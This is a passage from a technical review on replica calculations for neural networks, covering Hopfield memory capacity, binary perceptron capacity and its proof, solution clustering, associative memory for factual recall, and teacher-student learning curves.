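$$m = \mathbb{E}_z\tanh\beta\big(m+\sqrt{\alpha r}\,z\big),\qquad q = \mathbb{E}_z\tanh^2\beta\big(m+\sqrt{\alpha r}\,z\big),\qquad r = \frac{q}{[1-\beta(1-q)]^2}.$$

A neuron receives a signal $m$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha r$. The neurons respond to the other patterns and so become slightly correlated with them, and the equation for $r$ describes this feedback.

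At zero temperature these equations reduce to one. Let $u = m/\sqrt{\alpha r}$ be the ratio of signal to noise. A fraction $H(u)$ of the neurons is then wrong, so $m = 1-2H(u)$, and eliminating $r$ gives

$$\sqrt\alpha = \frac{1-2H(u)}{u} - 2G(u).$$

The right-hand side is zero at $u=0$, rises to a maximum of about 0.371 at $u\approx 2.14$ and then falls. The capacity is therefore $\alpha = 0.371^2\approx 0.138$, above which there is no solution with $m > 0$. Below the capacity there are two, and the one with the larger $u$ describes recall.

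Because the maximum is at a large value of $u$, recall fails abruptly. The error rate is about four in a million at a load of 0.05, 0.1% at 0.1, and under 2% just below 0.138, where $m = 0.967$. At slightly higher loads, the solution no longer exists. Just before the collapse, the noise variance is about 0.21, compared with 0.138 without feedback.

The network can recall patterns even when they are not its lowest-energy states. Amit and colleagues found that the recall states have the lowest energy only below a load of about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138, spin-glass states unrelated to any single pattern have lower energy. But energy barriers proportional to $N$ surround the recall states, so a network that starts close to a pattern stays close to it.

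### Broken symmetry and simulations

The symmetric solution cannot be exact at zero temperature, because its entropy is negative. But for the recall states, the entropy at capacity is only $-0.0014$ per neuron, compared with $-0.16$ in the SK model. Nearly all the neurons are frozen before replica symmetry breaks, so Amit and colleagues expected the correction to be small.

Their simulations gave a capacity of $0.145\pm0.009$, and they suspected that replica symmetry breaking explained the difference from the replica-symmetric value of 0.138. Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund calculated the capacity with one step of symmetry breaking and got 0.144, which seemed to confirm this. But Steffan and Kühn, in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, could not reproduce that value. They found 0.137905 with replica symmetry, 0.138186 with one step of symmetry breaking and 0.138187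 with two. They invited an independent check, which supported their numbers.

The first simulations were compatible with 0.138, but later, more precise ones gave slightly higher values. *A generalized Hopfield model to store and retrieve mismatched memory patterns* (2022) lists estimates of $0.143\pm0.001$ and $0.141\pm0.0015$, and concludes that replica symmetry breaking cannot account for all of the gap. Part of the gap probably arises because zero-temperature dynamics stops at any state where no single spin flip lowers the energy, and some of these states resemble a stored pattern even above 0.138. In their longer account, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation* (1987), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky also saw some overlap with stored patterns above this value, but with too many errors for useful recall.

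The disagreement is larger for patterns in which few neurons are active. With 10% of neurons active, Steffan and Kühn report a capacity of 0.483 with replica symmetry and 0.495 with one step of symmetry breaking, but $0.585\pm0.01$ in simulations. They consider the discrepancy unexplained.

Rigorous results for recall with errors cover only loads below the predicted capacity. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* that stable fixed points exist up to a load of 0.113. For small loads, their relation between load and error rate agrees with the replica calculation.

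### Perceptrons with binary weights

Hopfield's rule achieves only about 7% of the 2 patterns per weight that Gardner's calculation allows. Gardner's limit applies to weights that can take any real value. If each weight must be $+1$ or $-1$, there are only $2^N$ possible weight vectors, which can produce at most $2^N$ of the $2^P$ possible labellings. A random labelling is therefore achievable with probability at most $2^{N-P}$. This probability vanishes as $N$ grows if the load $P/N$ is above 1, so the capacity is at most 1 pattern per weight.

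In the replica calculation, only the entropic term changes. With replica symmetry and no margin, the free entropy is

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \underset{q,\,\hat q}{\mathrm{extr}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_z\log\big[2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z)\big]-\frac{\hat q(1-q)}2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\log H\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;t\right)\right\}.$$

Here $\hat q$ is the extra variable from the Fourier integral, which does not drop out for binary weights. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

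$$q=\mathbb{E}_z\tanh^2(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z),\qquad \hat q=\frac{\alpha}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\frac{G(u)}{H(u)}\right)^2\right],\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;t.$$

By Gardner's criterion, the capacity is the load at which $q$ reaches 1. In that limit $\hat q$ goes to infinity, and $\hat q(1-q)^2$ tends to $2/\pi$ by the first equation and to $\alpha/2$ by the second. Equating the two gives $\alpha = 4/\pi\approx1.27$, which is impossible.

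The criterion fails because $Z$ now counts solutions instead of measuring a volume, and a whole number cannot lie between 0 and 1. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard therefore looked for the load at which the free entropy itself, here the entropy of the solutions, reaches zero. They found

$$\alpha_c\approx0.833.$$

Below a load of 0.833, a typical training set has exponentially many solutions, and above that load it has none. At capacity, two typical solutions have an overlap of about 0.56, so they still differ in 22% of their weights when the last solutions disappear. The annealed average does not show this transition. For 100 weights, the average number of solutions at capacity is still about 100,000, because rare training sets have very many solutions.

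The zero-entropy criterion also applies to counting combinations of inputs. In *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025) consider a perceptron with real-valued weights that may use only $M$ of its $N$ inputs. If the inputs are picked at random, the capacity is 2 patterns per selected input. Picking the best combination raises the capacity, which matters when searching many measurements for a few that separate two groups of patients. To count the combinations that have a solution, Xu and colleagues raise the Gardner volume of each combination to a power $m$ and let $m$ go to zero, which gives 1 if the volume is positive and 0 otherwise. The capacity with the best combination is the load at which the entropy of this count reaches zero.

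### From prediction to proof

The value 0.833 went unproved for more than three decades. According to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026), Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, could show around 1998 only that the capacity lies between some small positive number and a number slightly below 1. Later work lowered the upper bound to 0.847.

A standard way to prove that solutions exist is to show that $\mathbb{E}Z^2$ is not much larger than $(\mathbb{E}Z)^2$. That fails here because the typical $Z$ is exponentially smaller than its average at every load. The solutions surround a centre that varies from one training set to another, and training sets with an unusual centre distort the averages. Jian Ding and Nike Sun avoided this problem by conditioning on an approximation to the centre obtained from AMP. They proved that solutions exist below Krauth and Mézard's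 value with a probability that stays above zero, and a separate sharp-threshold theorem raises this probability to 1. Brice Huang later proved that there are no solutions above Krauth and Mézard's value.

Both proofs relied on numerical conditions. Ding and Sun needed a function of one variable to be negative except at two points, and its derivatives to meet further conditions. Huang needed a function of two variables to be at most zero over the entire plane. Ordinary computer calculations supported these conditions but could not prove them, because of rounding errors.

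Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified the conditions with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it. If the computed interval for a function lies entirely below zero, the function is negative. Huang's condition was difficult to verify for two reasons. First, the plane is infinite, so Shmalo changed coordinates to map it into a bounded region. Second, the function reaches zero at one point, and an interval around zero doesn't determine the sign. Near that point, Shmalo instead proved that an upper bound on the function is concave along every ray from the point. Since the value and slope there are exactly zero, the function cannot rise above zero nearby.

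This completes the proof. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian and $\pm1$ inputs. *On Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Perceptron Models* (Chen and Mourrat, 2026) also describes the predicted capacity as established.

Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, proved that the replica-symmetric saddle-point equations have exactly one solution below a load of $4/\pi$ and none at or above it, so one never has to choose between several. The proof writes both sides of the equations as functions of $\hat q$, one increasing and the other decreasing, so they cross at most once. Ding and Sun already had this result at zero margin, with one step checked numerically. Nakajima's proof needs no numerical check and also covers positive margins. The saddle point persists up to $4/\pi$, well past the load at which no choice of weights can store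 all the patterns.

### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also predicted that solutions form tiny clusters far from one another at every load below capacity. This is a one-step RSB structure, like that of the random energy model. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (Huang, Wong and Kabashima, 2013) studied how many solutions lie at each distance from a given configuration. This line of work led to the stronger prediction that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to $N$.

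A short estimate shows why. Two weight vectors that differ in a small fraction $\delta$ of their weights have overlap $1-2\delta$, so they disagree on a random pattern with probability about $\frac2\pi\sqrt\delta$. If one of them is a solution, the other fits all $\alpha N$ patterns with probability of roughly

$$\exp\Big(-\frac2\pi\,\alpha N\sqrt\delta\Big).$$

The number of vectors at this distance is only about $\exp[N\delta\log(e/\delta)]$. For small enough $\delta$, $\sqrt\delta$ is much larger than $\delta\log(e/\delta)$, so no neighbour is likely to survive. The same is true at every positive load.

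The estimate assumes that one can choose a solution first and then draw patterns that agree with it, which produces training sets with more solutions than ordinary random ones. Mathematicians could correct for this difference in symmetric models, where a pattern is satisfied if $|w\cdot x|/\sqrt N\le\kappa$, but not in the original perceptron. In October 2026 Gong and Li proved the prediction without comparing the two kinds of training set. They drew the number of patterns from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of different kinds of constraint independent, and then needed only a correlation inequality. They showed that at every load and margin, in almost every training set that has solutions, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of them are isolated, where $c$ is a positive constant.

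Simple algorithms find solutions at moderate loads, and mathematicians have proved that they succeed at small loads. Isolated solutions seem to rule out such efficient training, because an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time would have to land exactly on one with nothing nearby to guide it.

The solutions that algorithms find are not typical. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) describes successful algorithms as always ending in extended clusters of many solutions close together. These clusters hold a vanishing fraction of all solutions. The free entropy counts every solution equally, so the clusters do not affect it.

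To find them, physicists changed what the calculation counts. Let $\mathcal N(\tilde w,\delta)$ be the number of solutions that differ from a reference vector $\tilde w$ in a fraction $\delta$ of the weights. The local entropy is $\frac1N\log\mathcal N(\tilde w,\delta)$. Instead of choosing $\tilde w$ as a typical solution, one gives more weight to references with many solutions around them:

$$Z_y(\delta)=\sum_{\tilde w}\mathcal N(\tilde w,\delta)^{\,y}.$$

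When $y$ is an integer, this counts groups of $y$ solutions around a common centre. Unlike $n$, the number $y$ does not go to zero. Larger values give more weight to the densest regions. Averaging $\log Z_y$ over training sets also requires the usual replicas, with $n\to0$.

The calculation predicts regions so dense that, in networks of finite size, "nearly every configuration in the region is a solution" (*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, 2019). The same paper derives a rigorous upper bound for groups of three or four solutions in the symmetric model, and this bound agrees with the replica result. Requiring a larger margin than necessary is another way to find crowded solutions. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) shows that solutions typical of a stricter margin can have exponentially many ordinary solutions around them.

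Abbe, Li and Sly proved part of this picture by showing that, at small loads, a cluster of solutions connected by single weight changes stretches almost all the way across the space of weight vectors. An efficient algorithm finds solutions inside it. According to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025), Abbe, Li and Sly also found clusters with a diameter proportional to $N$ at every load below capacity, subject to technical assumptions.

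Gong and Li's theorem implies that any such cluster is rare. Combined with another recent result, it also shows that, for Gaussian inputs, a successful algorithm must find atypical solutions if its output changes little when the patterns change slightly. Whether efficient algorithms fail at exactly the load where the large connected clusters disappear remains open. Physicists have suggested that the shape of the local entropy curve marks this point, but nobody has proved it.

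### Recalling facts

Language models store associations such as the country in which a city lies. In May 2026, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the capacity of a very simple model of this task. Each of $P$ inputs has a random Gaussian vector $e_\mu$ with $d$ components, and so does each of $P$ outputs, $u_\mu$. A matrix $W$ with $N=d^2$ weights assigns the score $u_\rho\cdot We_\mu$ to output $\rho$ for input $\mu$. Recall succeeds if the correct output always has the highest score:

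$$u_\mu\cdot We_\mu > u_\rho\cdot We_\mu\qquad\text{for all }\rho\neq\mu.$$

All the inputs compete over the same outputs, so the constraints are strongly correlated and the average no longer splits into one factor per example. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore gave each input its own independent set of competing outputs. In this decoupled model, a random $W$ satisfies one association with probability $1/P$ and all of them with probability $e^{-P\log P}$. With $d^2$ weights available, the capacity should occur when $P\log P$ is proportional to $d^2$. The rest follows Gardner's calculation. The solution set is convex, so replica symmetry is a reasonable assumption, and the overlap between solutions reaches 1 at

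$$\frac{P\log P}{d^2}=\frac12.$$

For $d=1{,}000$, this is about 46,000 associations, or one for every 21 weights.

The classical choice for $W$ is the Hebbian one, $\sum_\mu u_\mu e_\mu^{\mathsf T}$, which resembles Hopfield's rule and has a capacity of only $1/8$ on the same scale. If we rescale $W$ so that the wrong scores have variance 1, the highest of $P$ wrong scores is about $\sqrt{2\log P}$. Under the Hebbian rule the correct scores also fluctuate with variance 1, so their average must be about twice $\sqrt{2\log P}$ to keep even the lowest correct score above the wrong ones. The optimal matrix instead raises every correct score just above $\sqrt{2\log P}$. This halves the required average, which allows four times as many associations.

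To test the decoupling, Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices by gradient descent on both versions of the problem. The accuracy curves were indistinguishable, and the trained weights had similar singular values. Both versions stored more than the formula predicts at the sizes tested. This is expected under the theory, because corrections to the formula shrink only as $1/\log P$.

They also limited the rank of $W$, as in a two-layer linear network with a narrow middle layer. The capacity falls from 0.50 to 0.46 at half the full rank, and to 0.31 at a quarter. The solution set is no longer convex, but they proved that the replica formula still gives the exact capacity of the decoupled model. For the original problem with limited rank, they proved only that the capacity is at least this large.

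Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the full-rank capacity is $1/2$ for the original problem. They showed that it is achievable by storing most associations with the Hebbian rule and using a small reserved block of the matrix to repair those that fail.

The logarithm appears because the correct output must score higher than every competitor, just as recall without errors in Hopfield's network requires every neuron to be right. Barnfield and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, that the correct score exceed the average of the top fraction $f$ of its competitors, which places the correct output within that top fraction. The critical load $P/d^2$ then approaches a nonzero constant as the network grows. This constant is exactly Gardner's capacity $\alpha_c(\kappa)$ for a perceptron, with a margin $\kappa$ equal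 to the average of the top fraction $f$ of a standard Gaussian variable. If $f=1$, the margin is 0 and the load is 2. If $f=0.1$, the margin is about 1.75 and the load about 0.25, so a matrix with $d=1{,}000$ can hold roughly 250,000 associations, compared with 46,000 under the stricter requirement.

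## Learning curves for a student and a teacher

A perceptron trained on random labels has no rule to learn. When a teacher supplies the labels, the perceptron can learn the teacher's rule, and the replica calculation predicts how the test error falls as the training set grows. The only change from Gardner's calculation is that the teacher enters as one more weight vector.

### The teacher as one more replica

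The teacher $w^*$ is a random point on the same sphere as the students, and it labels each input $x$ by the sign of $w^* \cdot x$. The partition function $Z$ is now the fraction of students on the sphere that agree with the teacher on all $P$ examples. Gibbs learning means picking one of these agreeing students at random.

The review *Neural Networks* introduces a matrix of overlaps between students and a separate list of overlaps between each student and the teacher. It is simpler here to put all $n+1$ vectors into one overlap matrix $Q$. On a random input, all $n$ students are right if their $n$ Gaussian fields have the same sign as the teacher's. This is twice as likely as all $n+1$ fields being positive, which has probability $p(Q)$. Hence

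$$\mathbb{E} Z^n \approx \int dQ\; \exp\Big\{N\Big[\tfrac12\log\det Q + \alpha\log\big(2p(Q)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Apart from the factor 2, this is the storage formula for $n+1$ replicas without a margin. As the number of students $n$ goes to zero, only the teacher vector remains.

The training set does not indicate which compatible weight vector produced it. A randomly drawn teacher is therefore statistically the same as a randomly drawn student, and the overlap $R$ between student and teacher equals the overlap $q$ between two students. Replica symmetry is correct in this matched case, and Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the resulting predictions in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*.

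With every overlap equal to $R$, the determinant is $(1-R)^n(1+nR)$ and

$$p(Q) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[H(u)^{n+1}\big], \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}}\;t.$$

By symmetry $\mathbb{E}_t H(u) = 1/2$, so $\log(2p)$ vanishes at $n=0$, as it should. The terms proportional to $n$ give

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \underset{R}{\mathrm{extr}}\Big\{\tfrac12\big[\log(1-R)+R\big] + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[H(u)\log H(u)\big]\Big\}.$$

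In the storage problem, $\log H$ appeared without the weight $2H$. The weight is there because the teacher is a typical member of the current solutions, so a label that most of them predict is more likely to be the true one. Setting the derivative to zero and integrating by parts gives

$$R = 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{G(u)^2}{H(u)}\right].$$

As before, the test error is the angle between student and teacher divided by $\pi$:

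$$\epsilon = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

As with the capacity, the easiest way to draw the curve is to choose values of $R$ and compute $\alpha$ for each. The table also lists two other learning rules, explained below.

| Load $\alpha$ | Overlap $R$ | Gibbs error | Bayes-optimal error | Hebb's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| 2.54 | 0.80 | 0.205 | 0.148 | 0.212 |
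| 3.99 | 0.90 | 0.144 | 0.102 | 0.178 |
| 13.8 | 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.104 |

Nothing special happens at $\alpha = 2$, where random labels would become impossible to fit, because the teacher always fits its own labels and so a solution always exists.

### Why some rules learn faster than others

At large loads the differences between learning rules become simple:

| Learning rule | Test error at large $\alpha$ | Examples per weight for 1% error |
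|---|---|---|
| Hebb | $0.40/\sqrt\alpha$ | about 1,600 |
| Gibbs | $0.62/\alpha$ | 62 |
| Maximum margin | $0.50/\alpha$ | 50 |
| Bayes-optimal | $0.44/\alpha$ | 44 |

Hebb's rule sets the weights to the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every example contributes $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ on average in the teacher's direction, so that component grows in proportion to $P$. The components in the other directions have random signs and add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt{PN}$. The tangent of the angle to the teacher is the ratio of the two lengths, and

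$$\epsilon_{\rm Hebb} = \frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\alpha}} \approx \frac{0.40}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

This is the usual slow rate at which averaging reduces noise. The rule never checks whether the student already classifies an example correctly, and *Neural Networks* notes that it never learns to classify its whole training set correctly. At small loads it still does better than Gibbs learning, which picks a random student that fits every example, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

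A rule that fits every example can use the fact that the labels contain no noise. Suppose two compatible students typically disagree on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. A new example separates them only if it is one of those inputs, so it removes an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ from the logarithm of the remaining volume. The remaining region is roughly $\epsilon$ wide in each of $N$ directions, which makes this logarithm about $N\log\epsilon$. Adding $N$ examples raises $\alpha$ by 1, so

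$$\frac{d\log\epsilon}{d\alpha} = -c\,\epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon \approx \frac{1}{c\,\alpha}.$$

The replica formula supplies the constant, $c \approx 1.6$ for Gibbs learning.

The Bayes-optimal rule lets all compatible students vote on each new input. Their fields scatter symmetrically around the field of their average, so the majority gives the same output as the average weight vector. Since two students have overlap $R$, the average has squared length $RN$, and its inner product with the teacher is also $RN$. After normalisation the overlap is $\sqrt R$, and the error is $\arccos(\sqrt R)/\pi$. Near $R = 1$ this reduces the angle by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the prefactor of the error falls from 0.62 to 0.44. *Neural Networks* describes the Bayes classifier as one that a simple perceptron cannot implement. That is true of the exact vote in a finite network, but the difference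 between the vote and the average perceptron disappears for large $N$.

The maximum-margin student is the one whose smallest stability is as large as possible. It also lies well inside the compatible region, but only the nearest dividing planes determine its position, so it differs slightly from the region's average. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) derived the rate at which its error falls, $0.50/\alpha$, and used another method to prove the replica equations for a range of convex losses. Logistic regression with the best regularisation came within about $10^{-5}$ of the Bayes-optimal error. Squared loss on the $\pm1$ labels did much worse, with an error of $0.24/\sqrt\alpha$ at best. Their simulations with 1,000 weights, averaged over 20 training sets, matched the predicted curves.

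*Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* reports that the mean error at finite $N$ is lower than the theory predicts, and that the variation in error between training sets vanishes as $N$ grows. The ranking of the rules depends on the inputs. With correlated inputs, Hebb's rule generally keeps a residual error however large the training set is, whereas *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* finds that Gibbs and Bayes learning still reach perfect generalisation.

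### A sudden jump for binary weights

Géza Györgyi predicted in 1990 that the error drops abruptly to zero if the weights of both teacher and student can only be $\pm1$. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung studied the same kind of transition that year.

The simplest version has very noisy training, at a high temperature $T$, with a load that grows in proportion to $T$. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains that the overlap $R$ is then the only order parameter, and that it minimises

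$$f(R) = \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\arccos R - T\,S(R),$$

$$S(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\log\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\log\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

The first term is the energy, the number of training errors per weight. It favours students close to the teacher. The entropy $S$ measures how many students have overlap $R$, and it favours students far from the teacher because there are more of them.

Near the teacher, the energy term always outweighs the entropy term, by the same estimate that explains why typical solutions of the binary storage problem are isolated. So $R=1$ is a local minimum of $f$ at any load, with $f=0$. A second minimum lies at smaller $R$, where there are many mediocre students. Its value of $f$ rises with $\alpha/T$ and reaches zero at $\alpha/T\approx1.70$, where $R\approx0.58$. The error then jumps from 0.30 to 0. The second minimum survives until $\alpha/T\approx2.08$, so noisy training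 can remain stuck in it.

With continuous weights the entropy is $\frac12\log(1-R^2)$, which goes to minus infinity as $R$ approaches 1. This rules out perfect agreement between student and teacher at any finite load, and the error falls smoothly as the load increases.

Without noise, one can try counting students directly. The average number that have overlap $R$ with the teacher and fit all the examples is about

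$$\exp\big\{N\big[S(R) + \alpha\log(1-\epsilon(R))\big]\big\}.$$

Above $\alpha\approx1.45$ the exponent is negative for every $R<1$, so almost surely only the teacher is left. This argument is rigorous but not sharp, because rare training sets inflate the average. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues built a general theory of learning-curve bounds from similar ideas, and their bounds can reproduce sudden transitions.

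The quenched calculation gives the exact threshold, $\alpha\approx1.245$. Just below it, $R$ is about 0.69 and a typical student is wrong on 26% of new inputs. The entropy of these students reaches zero at the threshold, the same criterion that gave the storage capacity of 0.833. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) describes the same point as a crossing of two solutions, one with perfect and one with poor generalisation. Above the threshold, according to Scardecchia, the teacher is the only solution to a typical problem. Below it there are exponentially many solutions, and only its test error distinguishes the teacher from the others.

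Such jumps can also occur with continuous weights. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) finds a sudden learning transition in a continuous-weight perceptron with a periodic output, like Benatti and colleagues' sine-wave perceptron, once the oscillation is fast enough. At any fixed load, the error of a typical student tends to one half as the oscillation speeds up, even though the storage capacity grows. For any fixed oscillation speed, however, the error approaches $0.62/\alpha$ at large loads.

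### Typical errors and worst-case bounds

Statistical learning theory usually relies on uniform bounds, which limit the gap between test and training error for every student weight vector at once. One such bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible way. For this perceptron, this dimension is $N$, and the bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{N/P} = 1/\sqrt\alpha$.

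Rademacher complexity gives a tighter bound because it takes the distribution of the inputs into account. It measures how well the model can fit coin flips $s_\mu=\pm1$:

$$\mathcal R = \mathbb{E}\max_w \frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^P s_\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x^\mu) = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\epsilon_{\min},$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the lowest possible fraction of training errors on those random labels. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, pointed out that $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a ground-state energy, which physicists had been computing for decades. They could therefore use replicas to calculate the complexity instead of merely bounding it.

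Below Gardner's capacity of 2, the perceptron fits any random labels, so $\mathcal R = 1$ and the bound is worthless. Above it, $\mathcal R$ falls as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. A lower limit comes from trying Hebb's rule on the random labels, which gives $\mathcal R \ge 1-2H(1/\sqrt\alpha)$. This is 0.38 at a load of 4, where the Gibbs error is 0.14. At a load of 100 it is 0.08, compared with an actual error of about 0.006. (Abbara and colleagues' formula for the typical error gives twice the misclassification rate, so the true gap is even wider than their comparison suggests.)

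The replica-symmetric ground-state energy implies that $\mathcal R$ falls as $\alpha^{-1/3}$, which contradicts the rate of $\alpha^{-1/2}$ proved in learning theory. One step of replica symmetry breaking gives the correct exponent of $-1/2$.

Bounds that use the margin are no better. In Aubin and colleagues' setting, a standard bound for the maximum-margin student grows as $\sqrt\alpha$, while the actual error falls as $1/\alpha$. For networks with a hidden layer, Abbara and colleagues expect a range of loads in which $\mathcal R$ is still 1 but a typical student already generalises well.

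Uniform bounds have the advantage of holding for any labelling rule, however complicated, and for any way of choosing the student. Their looseness is partly unavoidable, because a guarantee for every student has to cover the worst ones. Aubin and colleagues cite a replica-style calculation in which some weight vectors have a gap of order $1/\sqrt\alpha$, even with a perceptron teacher.

The argument for typical-case theory is that training in practice does not pick out the worst student, and real labels are not random. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) uses the old perceptron curves, including the sudden jump, to argue that a smooth uniform bound can miss the shape of the learning curve. Typical-case theory requires a full specification of the teacher, student and inputs. For a learner that matches this specification, the typical curve is clearly a better prediction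 than the bound. How well the prediction holds under a different specification has to be checked case by case, and even a few random labels can change how fast the error falls.

### Rules with exceptions

Practical models have to learn rules and remember exceptions, as with regular and irregular verbs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines the teacher-student and storage settings to study both tasks at once. A fraction $\rho$ of the training examples, the facts, have random labels, and the teacher labels the rest. The student is not told which examples are facts. It should apply the rule to new inputs and return the random labels of the facts it has seen.

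A perceptron cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. If it recovered the teacher exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, shifts the balance from facts to rule. With 10% facts and almost no regularisation, solving the paper's threshold equation shows that a perceptron trained with the hinge loss (which penalises small stabilities) can fit every label up to a load of about 3.8. With squared loss the limit is 1. However, fitting every label makes the perceptron less accurate on the rule.

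Kernel regression, a much more flexible method, can escape the conflict. On these data, a kernel behaves like a linear perceptron of strength $\mu_1$ plus a term of strength $\mu_\star$ that adjusts each training output separately. The second term stores the facts. On new inputs it acts only as extra regularisation, of size $\mu_\star^2$. With squared loss, the best total regularisation for learning the rule is

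$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\rho)^2}-1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the explicit penalty. If $\mu_\star^2$ alone equals the right-hand side, $\lambda$ can go to zero. The model then recalls every fact and still has the lowest test error available with squared loss. With 10% facts and a load of 2.2, that error is 0.208, compared with 0.201 for the Bayes-optimal rule. If $\mu_\star$ is smaller, the model needs some explicit penalty and forgets some facts. If it is larger, the rule suffers.

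The facts impair generalization more at large loads. The Bayes-optimal error still falls as $1/\alpha$, but the error with squared loss falls only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$ for any of these kernels. Numerical solutions suggest that the hinge loss also gives $1/\sqrt\alpha$, although it achieves $1/\alpha$ without facts. It is not known whether any network can reach the $1/\alpha$ rate while also memorizing the facts.

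Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were cars with random labels. Kernel regression showed a similar trade-off, though the exact numbers differed. They then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars, froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. The last layer with the lowest test error still got some cars wrong in a two-layer network, but got every car right in a four-layer network with a similar number of parameters. The experiment does not show that depth alone is responsible, and the theory does not yet explain how training produces a representation that lets the last layer with the lowest test error also fit every car.

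### Training on the hardest examples

Random examples become less useful as learning proceeds because few of them fall where the remaining students disagree. A learner that can choose its own inputs can pick ones on which they do. If every example removes a fixed share of the remaining volume, the generalization error decays exponentially, by the same argument that gave the $1/\alpha$ rate for random examples. Sollich (1996), in *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine*, found this exponential decay for a network with many hidden units.

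Choosing from an existing data set is more common in practice. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, uses replicas to analyse a linear student that trains only on selected examples. The selector judges how hard an example is by its distance from a dividing plane of its own. When data are plentiful and this plane is the teacher's, squared loss on the full training set gives an error of order $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Keeping only about $2N$ of the hardest examples reduces it to

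$$\epsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{6\pi}\,\alpha} \approx \frac{0.230}{\alpha}.$$

The best selection is a pair of thin bands, one on each side of the teacher's plane, close to it but not touching. The reason is specific to squared loss, which trains the student to reproduce the labels $\pm1$ with a linear function. This is normally impossible because the inputs lie at different distances from the plane. Inside the bands, the distances are nearly equal, so the labels are almost exactly linear in the input.

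A thinner band makes the fit cleaner but leaves fewer examples. If the selector keeps a fraction $p$, the squared error is proportional to $p^2/(\alpha p-1)$, which is smallest at $p = 2/\alpha$, when the selector keeps $2N$ examples. The 2 comes from this trade-off here, though Dohmatob notes that it is also Gardner's capacity. Keeping all the examples nearest to the plane, without the small gap, gives $0.266/\alpha$.

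Both constants are better than the Bayes-optimal 0.44, which no rule can beat on randomly chosen examples. This is possible because the selector knows the teacher's plane, so its choices of examples carry information about it. The result therefore shows what ideal selection could achieve, not what a learner could do on its own.

The advice reverses when there are far fewer examples than weights. With a perfect selector, it is then best to keep the easiest 54%, which gives an error of about $0.5 - 0.286\sqrt\alpha$, compared with $0.5-0.254\sqrt\alpha$ for the full training set. The gain is modest, and using all the data is better if the selector's plane is far enough from the teacher's. Simulations matched the predictions in both regimes, with only 40 weights in the first and 20,000 in the second. Random matrix theory had already produced the same formulas for squared loss, so those results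 do not rest on replicas alone.

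## Recovering signals from noisy measurements

In the teacher-student problem, replica symmetry was correct because the teacher was statistically the same as a randomly drawn student. The same argument applies whenever someone measures an unknown signal indirectly and knows the probability distributions of both the signal and the noise. The replica method works most cleanly in this setting, where a single overlap determines the smallest possible error and the formula for that overlap also predicts how well a fast algorithm performs.

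### One model for many problems

A generalised linear model has a hidden signal $w^*$ with $N$ independent components from a known distribution $P_0$, the prior, with mean square $\rho$. Each of the $P$ measurements combines the components with known random weights and passes the result through an instrument:

$$z^\mu = \frac{w^*\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt N}, \qquad y^\mu \sim P_{\rm out}(y \mid z^\mu).$$

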